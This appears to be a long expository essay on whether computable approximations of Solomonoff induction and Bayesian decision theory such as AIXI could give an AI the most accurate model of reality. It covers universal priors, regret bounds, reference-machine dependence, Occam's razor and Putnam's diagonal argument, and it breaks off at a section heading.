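# Could computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory give an AI the most accurate model of reality?

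## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff devised around 1960. An ideal predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions according to those weights to forecast the next piece of data. Bayesian decision theory then uses probabilities for what may happen to select the action with the best results on average. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction exactly, because it would take infinite computing power, but programs can approximate it more or less closely. Some researchers have proposed building an AI that uses a computable approximation of Solomonoff induction to make predictions and Bayesian decision theory to choose actions.

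The hope behind the proposal is that if a formal standard of perfect reasoning exists, an AI that approximates it as closely as its hardware allows should reach the most accurate beliefs available to any reasoner on that hardware. Readers need a few ideas from probability and computer science to judge this argument, and one small example can illustrate most of them.

### Belief, evidence and action

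Suppose a sealed box prints a 0 or a 1 every second. Someone watching it thinks it holds either a coin-flipper, which prints 0 and 1 at random with equal chances, or an alternator, which prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly someone expects a claim to be true. So the watcher can give each device a probability even though the box already holds one or the other. The watcher's probabilities before the first digit appears are called the prior. Say the watcher has met far more coin-flippers than alternators, and so starts with 99% for the coin-flipper and 1% for the alternator.

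The box now prints 0101010101. An alternator was certain to print that, while a coin-flipper had a 1 in 1,024 chance. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

P(alternator | data) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/1024) ≈ 0.91

Ten digits have raised the alternator's probability from 1% to 91%. But if the box holds a device that alternates ten times and then prints only 1s, the watcher can never find out, because that hypothesis started with a probability of zero and no amount of evidence can raise it. Once the 1s break the alternating pattern, the alternator is ruled out and all of the watcher's belief moves to the coin-flipper, which is also wrong.

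The watcher predicts the next digit by averaging the two hypotheses' forecasts, using their current weights. This average, called a Bayesian mixture, gives a 0 a probability of about 0.956. The usual score for such a forecast is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The watcher loses 0.07 bits if the next digit is 0 and 4.5 bits if it is 1. A forecaster who says fifty-fifty every time loses exactly 1 bit per digit, and one who gave the actual outcome a probability of zero has an infinite loss.

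Over the first ten digits, the watcher's mixture loses 6.5 bits in total, while a forecaster who was sure of the alternator from the start loses none. The gap never exceeds log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, however long the box keeps alternating, because the alternator's prior was 1 in 100. Much of the mathematical appeal of Solomonoff induction comes from applying this bound to all programs at once.

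Acting on a probability also requires a utility, which is a number for how good each outcome would be. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. If a bet wins 10 points when the next digit is 0 and loses 50 when it is 1, the expected gain is 0.956 × 10 − 0.044 × 50, or about 7.4 points, so the watcher should accept. If the possible loss were 300 points, the watcher should decline, even though the probabilities are the same.

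### Programs and what they can compute

Alan Turing's model of a computer, the Turing machine, has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The alternator needs only two rules: in state A, write 0, move right and switch to state B; in state B, write 1, move right and switch to state A. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on their tape. An ordinary computer can do this too, within the limits of its memory.

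A quantity is computable if some program can work it out, to any required precision, in a finite time. The digits of π are computable. A general test for halting is not, because no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Solomonoff's theory replaces the watcher's two hypotheses with every program a universal machine can run, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some of those programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them, so the theory's exact predictions are uncomputable.

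### The case for building an approximation

The strongest form of the argument compares Solomonoff's mixture with a rival AI built on quite different principles. If the rival runs on a computer, its way of predicting is a program, so it already has some weight in the mixture. The mixture can therefore fall behind it by no more than a fixed number of bits, however much data arrives, just as the watcher could fall only 6.6 bits behind the believer in alternators. The same reasoning applies to every computable method, so none can predict much better than the mixture on any data. Decision theory turns good probabilities into good choices. The remaining problem is to engineer an AI that comes as close to this ideal as time and memory permit.

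Solomonoff himself believed this, and argued in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* that people who question the use of an uncomputable theory misunderstand approximation. Fractions work well as approximations of the square root of 2, even though no fraction equals it exactly. The closer an approximation comes to his theory's probabilities, he wrote, the more likely it is to share their good qualities. He acknowledged that, unlike with the square root, nobody can compute a useful limit on an approximation's remaining error. Someone planning a route through hundreds of cities has the same problem, but can still tell that one route is shorter than another and use the best one found, without knowing the shortest route of all.

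In 1997 Solomonoff described his theory, which he called algorithmic probability, as a kind of gold standard for induction, though critics dispute this. An abstract from the same year, in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, presents the theory as the ideal solution to the problem of induction and a series of approximations with limited resources as the practical solution. He wanted people to judge both by a single test, whether they give good probabilities for future events.

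According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff's work drew little attention until 1968, when the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who had reached similar ideas independently, began to refer to it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later extended the work from prediction to action. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) observed that decision theory solves the problem of acting well when the agent knows the true probabilities, and that Solomonoff's theory covers the case when it doesn't know them. He combined the two into an ideal agent, AIXI, which predicts with a universal mixture and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. He wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and that its major drawback was that it is uncomputable.

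This didn't put Hutter off, because he offered AIXI as a mathematical definition of the problem that AI is trying to solve. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has written down exactly what the driving problem is. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) compares AIXI's status with that of string theory in physics, as a candidate for a grand unification that would let researchers see existing AI methods as approximations of one thing. In *Uncertainty & Induction in AGI*, a talk that his lecture list places at a 2013 conference in Beijing, Hutter urged researchers on general AI to take AIXI seriously. When Hutter, by then also a senior researcher at DeepMind, spoke in Adelaide in November 2025, the announcement from the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML, 2025) still credited his books with the first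 sound and complete theory of superintelligent machines.

The argument is weakest in moving from the ideal to the approximation. The guarantee against rivals holds because the mixture includes every program. Any program that runs on real hardware has to omit nearly all of them, and it has no such guarantee against a rival it omits. Solomonoff wrote only that a close approximation is "more likely" to share the ideal's qualities, which is a reasonable expectation but not a theorem.

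### Yudkowsky's two claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, is only partly a supporter of the proposal, though he is often presented in this debate as its champion. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the journalist John Horgan for *Scientific American*'s blog network, he compared Bayes' theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. A car cannot run without dissipating energy, and in his view no process can produce an accurate map of the world without Bayesian structure somewhere in it. The process need not represent probabilities explicitly. For example, anyone who has reached a well-founded 99% confidence that the supermarket has milk must have had a good enough prior and strong enough evidence, even if they never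 calculated anything.

He had given the reasoning earlier, in the essay *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008). A mind may start out sharing no information with some part of its surroundings and later share ten bits, which means that its state now gives ten bits of information about the state of that part. Such information does not appear from nowhere, so the mind must have met evidence in between and processed at least some of it in the direction that Bayes' rule requires.

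In the comments on *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, a reader wrote that a Bayesian program with the right data cannot produce garbage. Yudkowsky replied that it can if its prior is wrong. On his view, Bayesian structure is necessary for finding truth but not sufficient. Another reader asked about true beliefs that evolution built into brains, so that their owners never had to infer them. A different commenter answered that natural selection can itself count as Bayesian inference, with gene frequencies as the prior and fitness as the evidence. That may be right, but if the term is that broad, "has Bayesian structure" excludes very few working designs and gives an engineer little guidance. Yudkowsky more or less granted this in the essay, where he wrote that knowing *that* a form of thinking is Bayesian is not much help without knowing *how*.

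Yudkowsky regarded direct attempts to approximate Solomonoff induction as a dead end, because much of the difficulty of intelligence lies in computing things efficiently and he doubted that this kind of search would ever find efficient ways to reason. He told Horgan that asking whether the brain is a Bayesian algorithm is like asking whether a Honda runs on a Carnot engine, the idealised heat engine of physics. The Honda is bound by the same laws as the ideal engine, but its parts look nothing like it. Yudkowsky (2015) similarly compared AIXI to a perfect rolling sphere, which is unrealistic but which one has to be able to picture before moving on to harder cases. His claim that every accurate mind has Bayesian structure therefore does not support trying to build one by imitating Solomonoff induction.

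### What "most accurate" could mean

Popular accounts of the theory have claimed more than its mathematics proves. The tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* describes the project as finding an algorithm for truth, which would produce an artificial intelligence when run on a computer. A commenter on the tutorial objected that no theorem shows the method finding truth in our world. The theorems show that it beats other methods at certain games, of which log loss is the simplest. The disagreement arises because the phrase "the most accurate model of reality" can mean at least three things.

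The most accurate model of reality can mean the one that best predicts the next observation. Log loss measures this kind of accuracy, and Solomonoff's guarantee covers it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Solomonoff induction*, gave the example of a robot with three years of webcam images, for which the theory is an ideal way to work out what the robot will probably see next.

The most accurate model can also mean the one that correctly describes what the world contains. The watcher who has settled on the alternator can predict every digit and still not know whether the box holds a circuit, a clockwork drum or a clerk with a keyboard. All three print the same digits, so log loss cannot distinguish them. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, illustrates the practical problem with the task of using a Jupiter-sized computer to make as much diamond as possible. The computer could use brute force to find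 programs that reproduce its sensory data. But each program would be a black box that outputs bits, and nobody knows how to make the computer identify the carbon atoms represented inside it.

A defender of the proposal can answer that a model that keeps predicting well through every possible experiment must match the world in all the ways that matter. For example, the clerk and the clockwork give different images when the lid is open, so a model must distinguish them to predict those images. This reply has some force, but it is an extra argument about what experiments reveal and isn't part of the guarantee about log loss.

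Finally, the phrase can mean the model that supports the best actions. For example, a camera over a harbour might take images in which nearly all the information is ripples on the water, while a single lamp warns of storms. A model that saves a few bits per image on the ripples but loses one on the lamp, compared with another model, has a better log loss but is a worse guide to whether to put to sea. A model can also support good actions without describing the world truly. Navigators can find their position with star charts that treat the sky as a sphere turning around the Earth.

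### The parts of the design

To build a working machine from the proposal, a designer must supply six things, and the theory specifies some of them much more explicitly than others.

- A prior, which fixes how much weight each hypothesis has before any data comes in. Solomonoff's rule about program length settles this once someone has chosen the programming language in which to count the length.
- A computable stand-in for that prior, since no machine can use the real one.
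- A rule for acting. Hutter's is to maximise expected reward, where the reward is a number that arrives along with each observation.
- An input channel. In Hutter's model the environment writes symbols on a tape and the agent reads them, so the evidence arrives already in the form of definite symbols. A robot's designers have to decide what counts as a symbol, and how far to trust the camera.
- A link from those inputs to the world, so that a belief about pixels can become a belief about ships, carbon atoms or the robot's own wiring.
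- A supply of hypotheses. The ideal predictor has every program from the start and never needs a new idea. A real machine holds a tiny selection, like the watcher with only two devices in mind, and has to get the right hypothesis from somewhere before Bayes' rule can do anything with it.

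## A prior over every computer program

The watcher in front of the sealed box started with 99% on the coin-flipper because of earlier experience with other devices. A machine that has seen nothing yet has no such experience, and Bayes' rule does not supply the starting weights. Solomonoff used the lengths of computer programs to set them. The guarantees that follow have short proofs, so we can see exactly which assumptions they use.

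### Building the prior

A reference machine is a universal Turing machine that reads its program bit by bit from one tape and writes its output on another, where it can never erase. If a fair coin toss determines each bit of the program tape, the chance of getting a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n), since each further bit halves it. The universal prior gives a string x the probability M(x) that the machine's output begins with x.

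M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Without a rule about what counts as a separate program, the weights in the sum can total more than 1. In a dialogue about the theory, Yudkowsky gives the example of "0", "1" and "01", which would have weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 if all three were programs. The usual remedy is to count a program only up to the last bit it needs to print x. No counted program is then the beginning of another, so the weights total at most 1.

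In *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis under Hutter, Legg (2008) compared two C programs. One prints 1s forever and takes 28 characters. The other prints the digits of π and would be at least ten times as long. At eight bits per character, the π program's weight is more than 2^2,000 times smaller.

To predict the next bit, divide one sum by another. With x1 standing for x followed by a 1,

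P(next bit is 1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

The denominator sums over every program that has printed the data so far, and the numerator sums over the ones that then print a 1. This is Bayes' rule again, since programs whose output doesn't match the data drop out of both sums. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than 1. Dividing by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x) makes them add up to 1.

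Programs with a fixed output can still represent a coin-flipper. One short program makes the machine copy the rest of its tape to the output, so the remaining coin tosses become the output and any ten digits have a chance of 1 in 1,024, as they should. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe a second construction that makes this more explicit, a Bayesian mixture of all computable sources. A source is any rule that gives probabilities to strings, and each source μ has the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. (Strictly, the mixture also includes some sources whose probabilities a program can only approach from below.) The two constructions agree up to a constant factor.

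### Two programs that fit the same data

Suppose the box has printed 0101010101, and that a 12-bit program on the reference machine prints 0101 and so on forever. A 22-bit program alternates for ten digits and then prints only 1s. Both fit the data perfectly. Their weights are 1 in 4,096 and 1 in 4,194,304, so the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. The odds are the same after ten digits, because each program was certain to print what appeared. Leaving out all other programs, the probability that the next digit is 0 is

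2^(−12) / (2^(−12) + 2^(−22)) = 1,024/1,025 ≈ 0.999

If the next symbol is 0, the mixture loses about 0.001 bits and the longer program is ruled out. If it is 1, the mixture loses about 10 bits and the longer program gets all the weight.

Any finite data set has rival explanations of this kind. Legg gives the example of the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. The formula 2n − 1 fits it and gives 9 as the next term. The formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also fits it, but gives 33. The four numbers support both formulas equally, so any preference for 9 must come from the prior.

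### The regret bound

Write w(i) for the weight of hypothesis i and μᵢ(x) for the probability it gives to the whole string x. The mixture's probability for x is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + …

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x)

This property is called domination, and Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe it as the key to the theory's convergence results. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the version for M. If the code for a machine takes ℓ bits, M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the chance that the machine prints x from random input.

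The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its successive digits, so a predictor's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the string. Regret is the extra total loss that one predictor suffers compared with another on the same data. The mixture's regret against hypothesis i is therefore

log₂(μᵢ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1 / w(i)) = −log₂ w(i)

That is the whole proof, which the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) sets out in a chapter also called *Solomonoff Induction*. The proof makes no assumption about where the data came from and holds for every sequence.

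A rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a weight of 2^(−1,000), so the mixture's total loss never exceeds the rule's by more than 1,000 bits. If the rule predicts every digit with certainty and is always right, the mixture can give the correct digit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, because it loses at least one bit each time. The bound is useful only when the data are much longer than the rule. Over a million digits, the average loss is at most a thousandth of a bit per digit, but over 500 digits the bound is worthless, since giving both possible digits equal probability every time would lose only 500 bits.

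Yudkowsky's dialogue applies the bound to a human infant by treating the brain-wiring instructions in DNA as a program of perhaps 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits. The bound does not support one speaker's inference that, after a single second of video, the mixture would predict the vast majority of pixels in the next frame at least as well as the infant. An uncompressed frame in the example has about 66 million bits, so the allowance could cover nine whole frames that the infant predicts perfectly while the mixture assigns even odds to every bit. The theorem allows those frames to arrive at any time, even in the second year.

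### The squared-error bound

When a source is random, nobody can predict every digit, and the best possible forecast is the source's own probability. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that his mixture approaches this forecast for every computable source μ. At each step, take the gap between the mixture's probability and the true one, square it, and add the results for the two possible digits. Over an endless sequence, the expected total of these squared errors is at most

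(ln 2) K(μ) ≈ 0.69 K(μ)

up to an additive constant in Rathmanner and Hutter's version. Legg's figure is half as large because he counts the error on only one of the two digits. He shows where domination enters the proof. A general inequality, which holds for any predictor, limits the total squared error to the expected natural logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x). Domination then limits that logarithm to (ln 2) K(μ).

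For a source of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 693. A prediction that is off by a tenth on both digits adds 0.02, so on average at most about 35,000 predictions in the endless sequence can be that bad.

Because the total error over infinitely many steps is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, but they can come at any time. A source may print a long, simple stretch and then switch to something complicated, and K(μ) already includes the information needed to describe the switch, however late it comes. Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on future errors alone, which depends on the complexity of the source given the data so far. In their example, a source repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The original bound allows roughly a million errors, but after one copy of the image, the bound on the remaining errors falls to a small constant. That improvement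 depends on the future resembling the past, which no amount of past data can confirm.

After n 1s in a row, M gives a 0 a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), because a program that prints n 1s and then a 0 has to specify n. This probability does not fall steadily as n grows. A 0 is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 has a shorter description. Rathmanner and Hutter see some sense in being cautious about simple numbers, and add that both probabilities are tiny.

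None of this guarantees that any single prediction will be correct. If the source is a fair coin, the mixture's probability of heads will settle close to 50%, and anyone who uses it to guess the next toss will be wrong about half the time.

### Does the data come from a computable source?

The squared-error bound assumes that a computable source produces the data. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption. They argue that every model scientists use consists of precise rules, which a program can follow. Quantum randomness fits too if the machine has a supply of random bits. But this argument relies on the models scientists use, and they could hardly use ones they couldn't write down and calculate with. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who quipped in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, is not subject to the computability restrictions of statisticians. The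 claim that every sequence we could ever encounter has a computable source is a claim about physics, and Sterkenburg thinks it is hard to evaluate.

The regret bound avoids this problem because it compares the mixture only with other methods and holds whatever nature is like. Every method people can develop is plausibly computable. Sterkenburg sees a resemblance between this argument and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed, so he tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. His argument was not convincing, but the mixture comes much closer to his goal.

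Rathmanner and Hutter extend the same idea to uncomputable sources. If any computable predictor does well on such a source, so does the mixture. For example, a coin's chance of landing heads might be an uncomputable number. No program can compute that number, but a short program can estimate it from the tosses so far with increasing accuracy, and the mixture's total prediction loss is only a few bits higher than that program's.

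The assumption therefore matters little if the aim is to predict as well as any program could, but it matters more if the aim is the most accurate model of reality. In an uncomputable world, every program could predict badly, and so could the mixture. The mixture is also not itself computable, a difficulty discussed in the next section.

### The choice of reference machine

These lengths depend on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much they can change from one machine to another. A universal machine can run programs written for any other machine if it first reads an interpreter, so a program of n bits on one machine becomes a program of n + c bits on the other, where c is the length of the interpreter. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object therefore differs between the two machines by at most a constant that is the same for every object.

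A constant of c bits can still change probabilities by a very large factor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that the prior weights change by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about 10^60 for a modest c of 100 bits.

The theorem also assumes that someone has fixed both machines before looking at the data. If a machine can be chosen afterwards, the gap between the two has no limit. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1 bit. Sterkenburg writes that the gap between two machines on a particular sequence can be "literally anything". In the example with two programs, exchanging their codes makes the alternator 22 bits long and its rival 12. Both the old and new machines are universal and satisfy every theorem described so far, but on the new one the probability that the next digit is 1 becomes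 0.999.

One reply is that enough data will make the difference negligible. Yudkowsky's dialogue illustrates this with a machine rigged so that a 1-bit code stands for the hypothesis that every digit has a 99% chance of being 1, while a sensible rule that learns the frequency of 1s takes 200 bits. If the actual digits are half 1s and half 0s, the rigged hypothesis loses more than two bits per digit relative to the sensible rule, which overtakes it within 100 digits. The rigged hypothesis could stay ahead for much longer only if all the good alternatives had absurdly long codes. Even if the machine needed two billion bits to describe a fair coin, the fair-coin hypothesis would overtake the rigged one within a year at 60 digits a second.

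The washing-out has limits. Sterkenburg notes that on an arbitrary sequence the theory guarantees only that the two predictors' average loss per digit converges, not that their predictions do. Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), argues that anyone who also relies on computable approximations cannot appeal to the washing-out. It also doesn't help when data are scarce. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest giving the machine all existing scientific knowledge first, so that it never has to predict from a short sequence. That seems sensible for any machine with access to that knowledge, but it helps only if the text is long compared with the interpreter.

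Another reply is that rigged machines are unnatural. Rathmanner and Hutter propose that a machine is natural if a short interpreter for it exists on some agreed reference machine. A machine with a long, arbitrary string built into its hardware would fail this test because its interpreter would have to include the string. But the test requires an agreed reference machine, and they admit that there is no consensus on one and that the problem of finding the best one appears to be philosophically unsolvable. Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests that a reasonable machine is one that somebody could build from a small number of physical parts, and claims only that, under the theory, people who rig their prior must do so openly.

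More recent work has not removed the choice either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one simple machine and write programs in whatever language they like, with interpreters to translate. This keeps the constants small, but agreeing on a machine provides no evidence about the world. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a prior over the universal machines themselves and shows that averaging over all of them leads back to the same class of priors, so the arbitrary choice of a machine becomes an arbitrary choice of weights on machines. It also cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter that, for agents that act, a suitable machine can make any behaviour optimal.

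*Realism about the external world* (2026) would count a result as a prediction of such a theory only if it holds on every universal machine. For example, on every machine, the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as a run of 1s grows. This is a reasonable standard for a theory, but a robot needs a specific probability for the next digit now, and that probability depends on which machine is used.

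How much this matters depends on the question. For a robot whose camera delivers four billion bits a second, an interpreter of 10,000 bits is negligible. But if two theories fit all the existing data and differ only about an experiment that nobody has run, a swing of 10,000 bits would decide between them. A reasoner most needs a good prior in cases like this.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

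Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the universal prior supports it, without assuming at the start that simpler programs are more likely. They give equal weight to all programs of some large length, say 30 bits. Bits after the end of a working program don't change what it prints, so 262,144 of these strings behave like the 12-bit alternator and only 256 behave like its 22-bit rival, again a ratio of 1,024 to 1. They call this argument a fundamental justification for the razor. Hutter goes further in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), writing that science is the application of Ockham's razor and that simple explanations are more likely to lead to correct predictions.

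But treating strings equally gives different probabilities in different codes. Sunehag and Hutter themselves give the example of a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code first separates fruit from vegetables and then divides the fruit, equal treatment at each step gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the apple and orange 1/4 each. If each object has its own letter, all three get 1/3. So Rathmanner and Hutter's argument starts from indifference between programs in a chosen language, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference machine.

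Sterkenburg objects that the proofs don't depend on simplicity. The mixture is reliable because it dominates every hypothesis, which requires only that each hypothesis have some positive weight. If the alternator had weight 2^(−22) and its rival 2^(−12), both regret bounds would still hold with the numbers exchanged. He also points to a theorem that the whole family of universal priors stays the same if the tosses that fill the program tape come from a biased coin. With a coin that lands on 0 nine times in ten, a program of twenty 0s has a probability of about 12%, while a program of five 1s has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The longer program is then far more probable than the shorter one, and the theory's guarantees are unchanged.

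Rathmanner and Hutter offer a possible answer when they note that any other reasonable prior gives bounds that are about the same or weaker. This is because, if a program can compute a set of weights, a hypothesis with weight w has a description of about −log₂ w bits, so the weight 2^(−K) can be smaller than w only by a constant factor. This is a real advantage of weighting by program length, but it is another domination result, this time for sets of weights, and the constant again depends on the machine. Sterkenburg seems to be right about what the proofs use.

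Yudkowsky's dialogue gives another argument for Occam's razor. There are infinitely many hypotheses but only a finite amount of probability, so no more than 100 can have a probability of 1% or above, and the probabilities must approach zero further down any list. If only finitely many hypotheses are at or below any given level of complexity, then sufficiently complex ones must be improbable. The other speaker replies that this argument works for any way of counting complications and does not need computer programs. It also allows a thousand bizarre hypotheses at the top of the list, so it gives no reason to choose 9 over 33.

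These arguments show that the mixture learns the truth with little prediction error if the truth is simple, but not that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious foundation for the stronger claim, and attributes the preference for simplicity in machine learning to practical concerns about computation and predicting beyond the training data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) is more favorable to the link with Solomonoff's theory but leaves the philosophical question open.

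Program length at least makes Occam's razor more precise. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky recounts that when astronomers first suggested that hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies, some people objected that this multiplied entities by adding a vast number of stars. A program that simulates stars needs few extra lines to simulate more of them, so the objection fails by this measure.

This precision helps a designer only after someone has chosen which descriptions count. Any predictor that assigns probabilities also defines a code that gives probable strings short descriptions, so every such predictor favours simplicity by some measure. Sterkenburg therefore argues that, for a machine that has to run, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses is empty until the designer specifies the code, and that this choice is an assumption about the data the machine will meet.

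## Why the ideal predictor cannot be computed

Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable because no general method can tell which of its programs will stall. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor, however it is built, can learn everything the mixture learns. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam argued that an adequate formula should be computable and should eventually detect any computable pattern in the data, as he thought human scientists would. His proof shows that no formula can meet both requirements.

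### Putnam's diagonal argument

For any computable predictor, we can write a second program that generates digits the predictor predicts poorly. Before printing each digit, the second program calculates the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1, then chooses a digit whose probability is one half or less. Such a digit always exists, because two probabilities above one half would add up to more than 1.

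For example, Laplace's rule of succession says the next digit is 1 with probability (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of digits so far + 2). If the second program prints 0 when there is a tie, the first six steps are as follows.

| Digits so far | Probability of a 1 | Digit printed | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
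| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The result is the alternator's sequence. After ten digits the counting rule has lost 11.4 bits, more than the 10 bits fifty-fifty guessing would lose, and its predictions will never follow the pattern.

Adding the alternator as a hypothesis does not fix the predictor. A Bayesian mixture with half its weight on the alternator and half on the counting rule learns 0101… quickly, but it gives an opening 0 a probability of 0.75, so the second program now prints a 1. That rules out the alternator and leaves only the counting rule. The mixture never learns the resulting sequence, 1001010101…, even though the digits alternate from the third one on.

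Every computable predictor likewise loses at least one bit per digit forever on its own diagonal sequence. Yet a program prints that sequence, so the sequence is computable, and another predictor containing the program would lose nothing on it. Sterkenburg gives the general proof in a few lines. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, used the same construction to show that no computable method can be complete, meaning able to find every regularity in the data.

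Under the theorem, each predictor fails on some sequence, but different predictors can fail on different sequences, and these need not contain patterns that matter. A mixture that includes every short, fast program will learn every pattern that such programs produce, so its diagonal sequence must be long to describe or slow to compute. There is no obvious reason for that sequence to occur in nature, but an opponent with a copy of the AI and a faster computer might produce it.

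Putnam believed that scientists escape the problem because they don't follow a fixed formula. They use the first hypothesis on their list that fits the data, and they will settle on a true one if anyone proposes it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), answers that any computable way of proposing hypotheses must also leave out some computable ones, and that a Bayesian who received the same proposals could learn from them too. So Putnam's theorem gives no reason to prefer another method to a Bayesian one.

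The construction also proves that M, the universal prior, is uncomputable. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) suppose that a program could compute M. M's diagonal sequence would then be computable, so some program of, say, 1,000 bits would print it, and M would have to give every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1,000). But M gives each digit a probability of at most one half, so the first 1,001 digits have a probability of at most 2^(−1,001), which contradicts that lower bound.

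### Approaching the ideal from below

Solomonoff's theory avoids Putnam's argument because it requires something weaker than computability. Leonid Levin worked out the mathematics around 1970. A computer can run all the programs on the reference machine by giving each a little time in turn. Whenever a program finishes printing x, the computer adds that program's weight to a running total, which never falls and converges to M(x). A quantity that a program can approach from below in this way is called semi-computable. Because some programs stall after printing x, M's probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1, which makes M a semi-measure.

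Allowing programs to stall blocks the diagonal argument. Suppose a program could list every program that takes a whole number and always finishes with a whole number as its answer. A new program could then take a number n, run the nth program on n, and add 1. It would always finish, so it should be on the list, yet it would differ from every program there. If the list may include programs that never finish, the new program can be on it without contradiction, because it runs forever when given its own number. Similarly, a program can list all the semi-computable semi-measures, and M is on that list and dominates everything on it.

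M therefore seems to satisfy slightly weaker versions of both of Putnam's demands. But M gives probabilities for whole strings, while a predictor needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The search raises its estimates of the numerator and denominator at different times, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall.

Suppose the 12-bit alternator, one of the two programs that fit 0101010101, runs slowly. The search finds the 22-bit program first, and that program prints a 1 next, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 100%. An hour later the alternator finishes the ten digits and prints a 0, and the estimate drops to 0.1%. After a month, a very slow 9-bit program prints the same ten digits followed by a 1, and the estimate jumps to 89%. If the search never finds another program that fits, 89% is the ideal prediction, but nobody watching the search could know whether it will find one.

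Leike and Hutter proved that this problem is unavoidable. No program can approach the ideal predictions from below. They are only limit-computable, which means that a program's successive guesses converge to the right value, but nothing indicates when they are close.

Sterkenburg has a simpler proof. It assumes, for contradiction, that a program could approach the ideal predictor's probabilities from below. A second program uses these estimates to print 1s until the estimate for another 1 passes one half, then prints a 0, and repeats this forever. The estimate must pass one half each time, because otherwise the sequence would continue with endless 1s, which the ideal predictor would learn. Since the estimate can only rise, the true probability of a 1 is also above one half whenever the program prints a 0. The resulting sequence is computable, so the ideal predictor should learn it, but it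 never does because it gives 1 a probability above one half before every 0. The proof does not rule out limit-computable predictions, because those estimates can fall back after passing one half.

Correcting the prior does not make the predictor computable. Leike and Hutter show that if designers rescale M so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1, even the probabilities of whole strings become only limit-computable. If they remove the programs that eventually stall, the result on some reference machines is not even limit-computable, because no finite run can confirm that a program will keep printing forever.

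Another response is to accept limit-computable predictors as legitimate and look for the best of them. Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's argument also applies to these predictors, because each one fails on some limit-computable sequence. The same is true at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems, so no level contains a predictor that is universal for that level.

### Answering by a deadline

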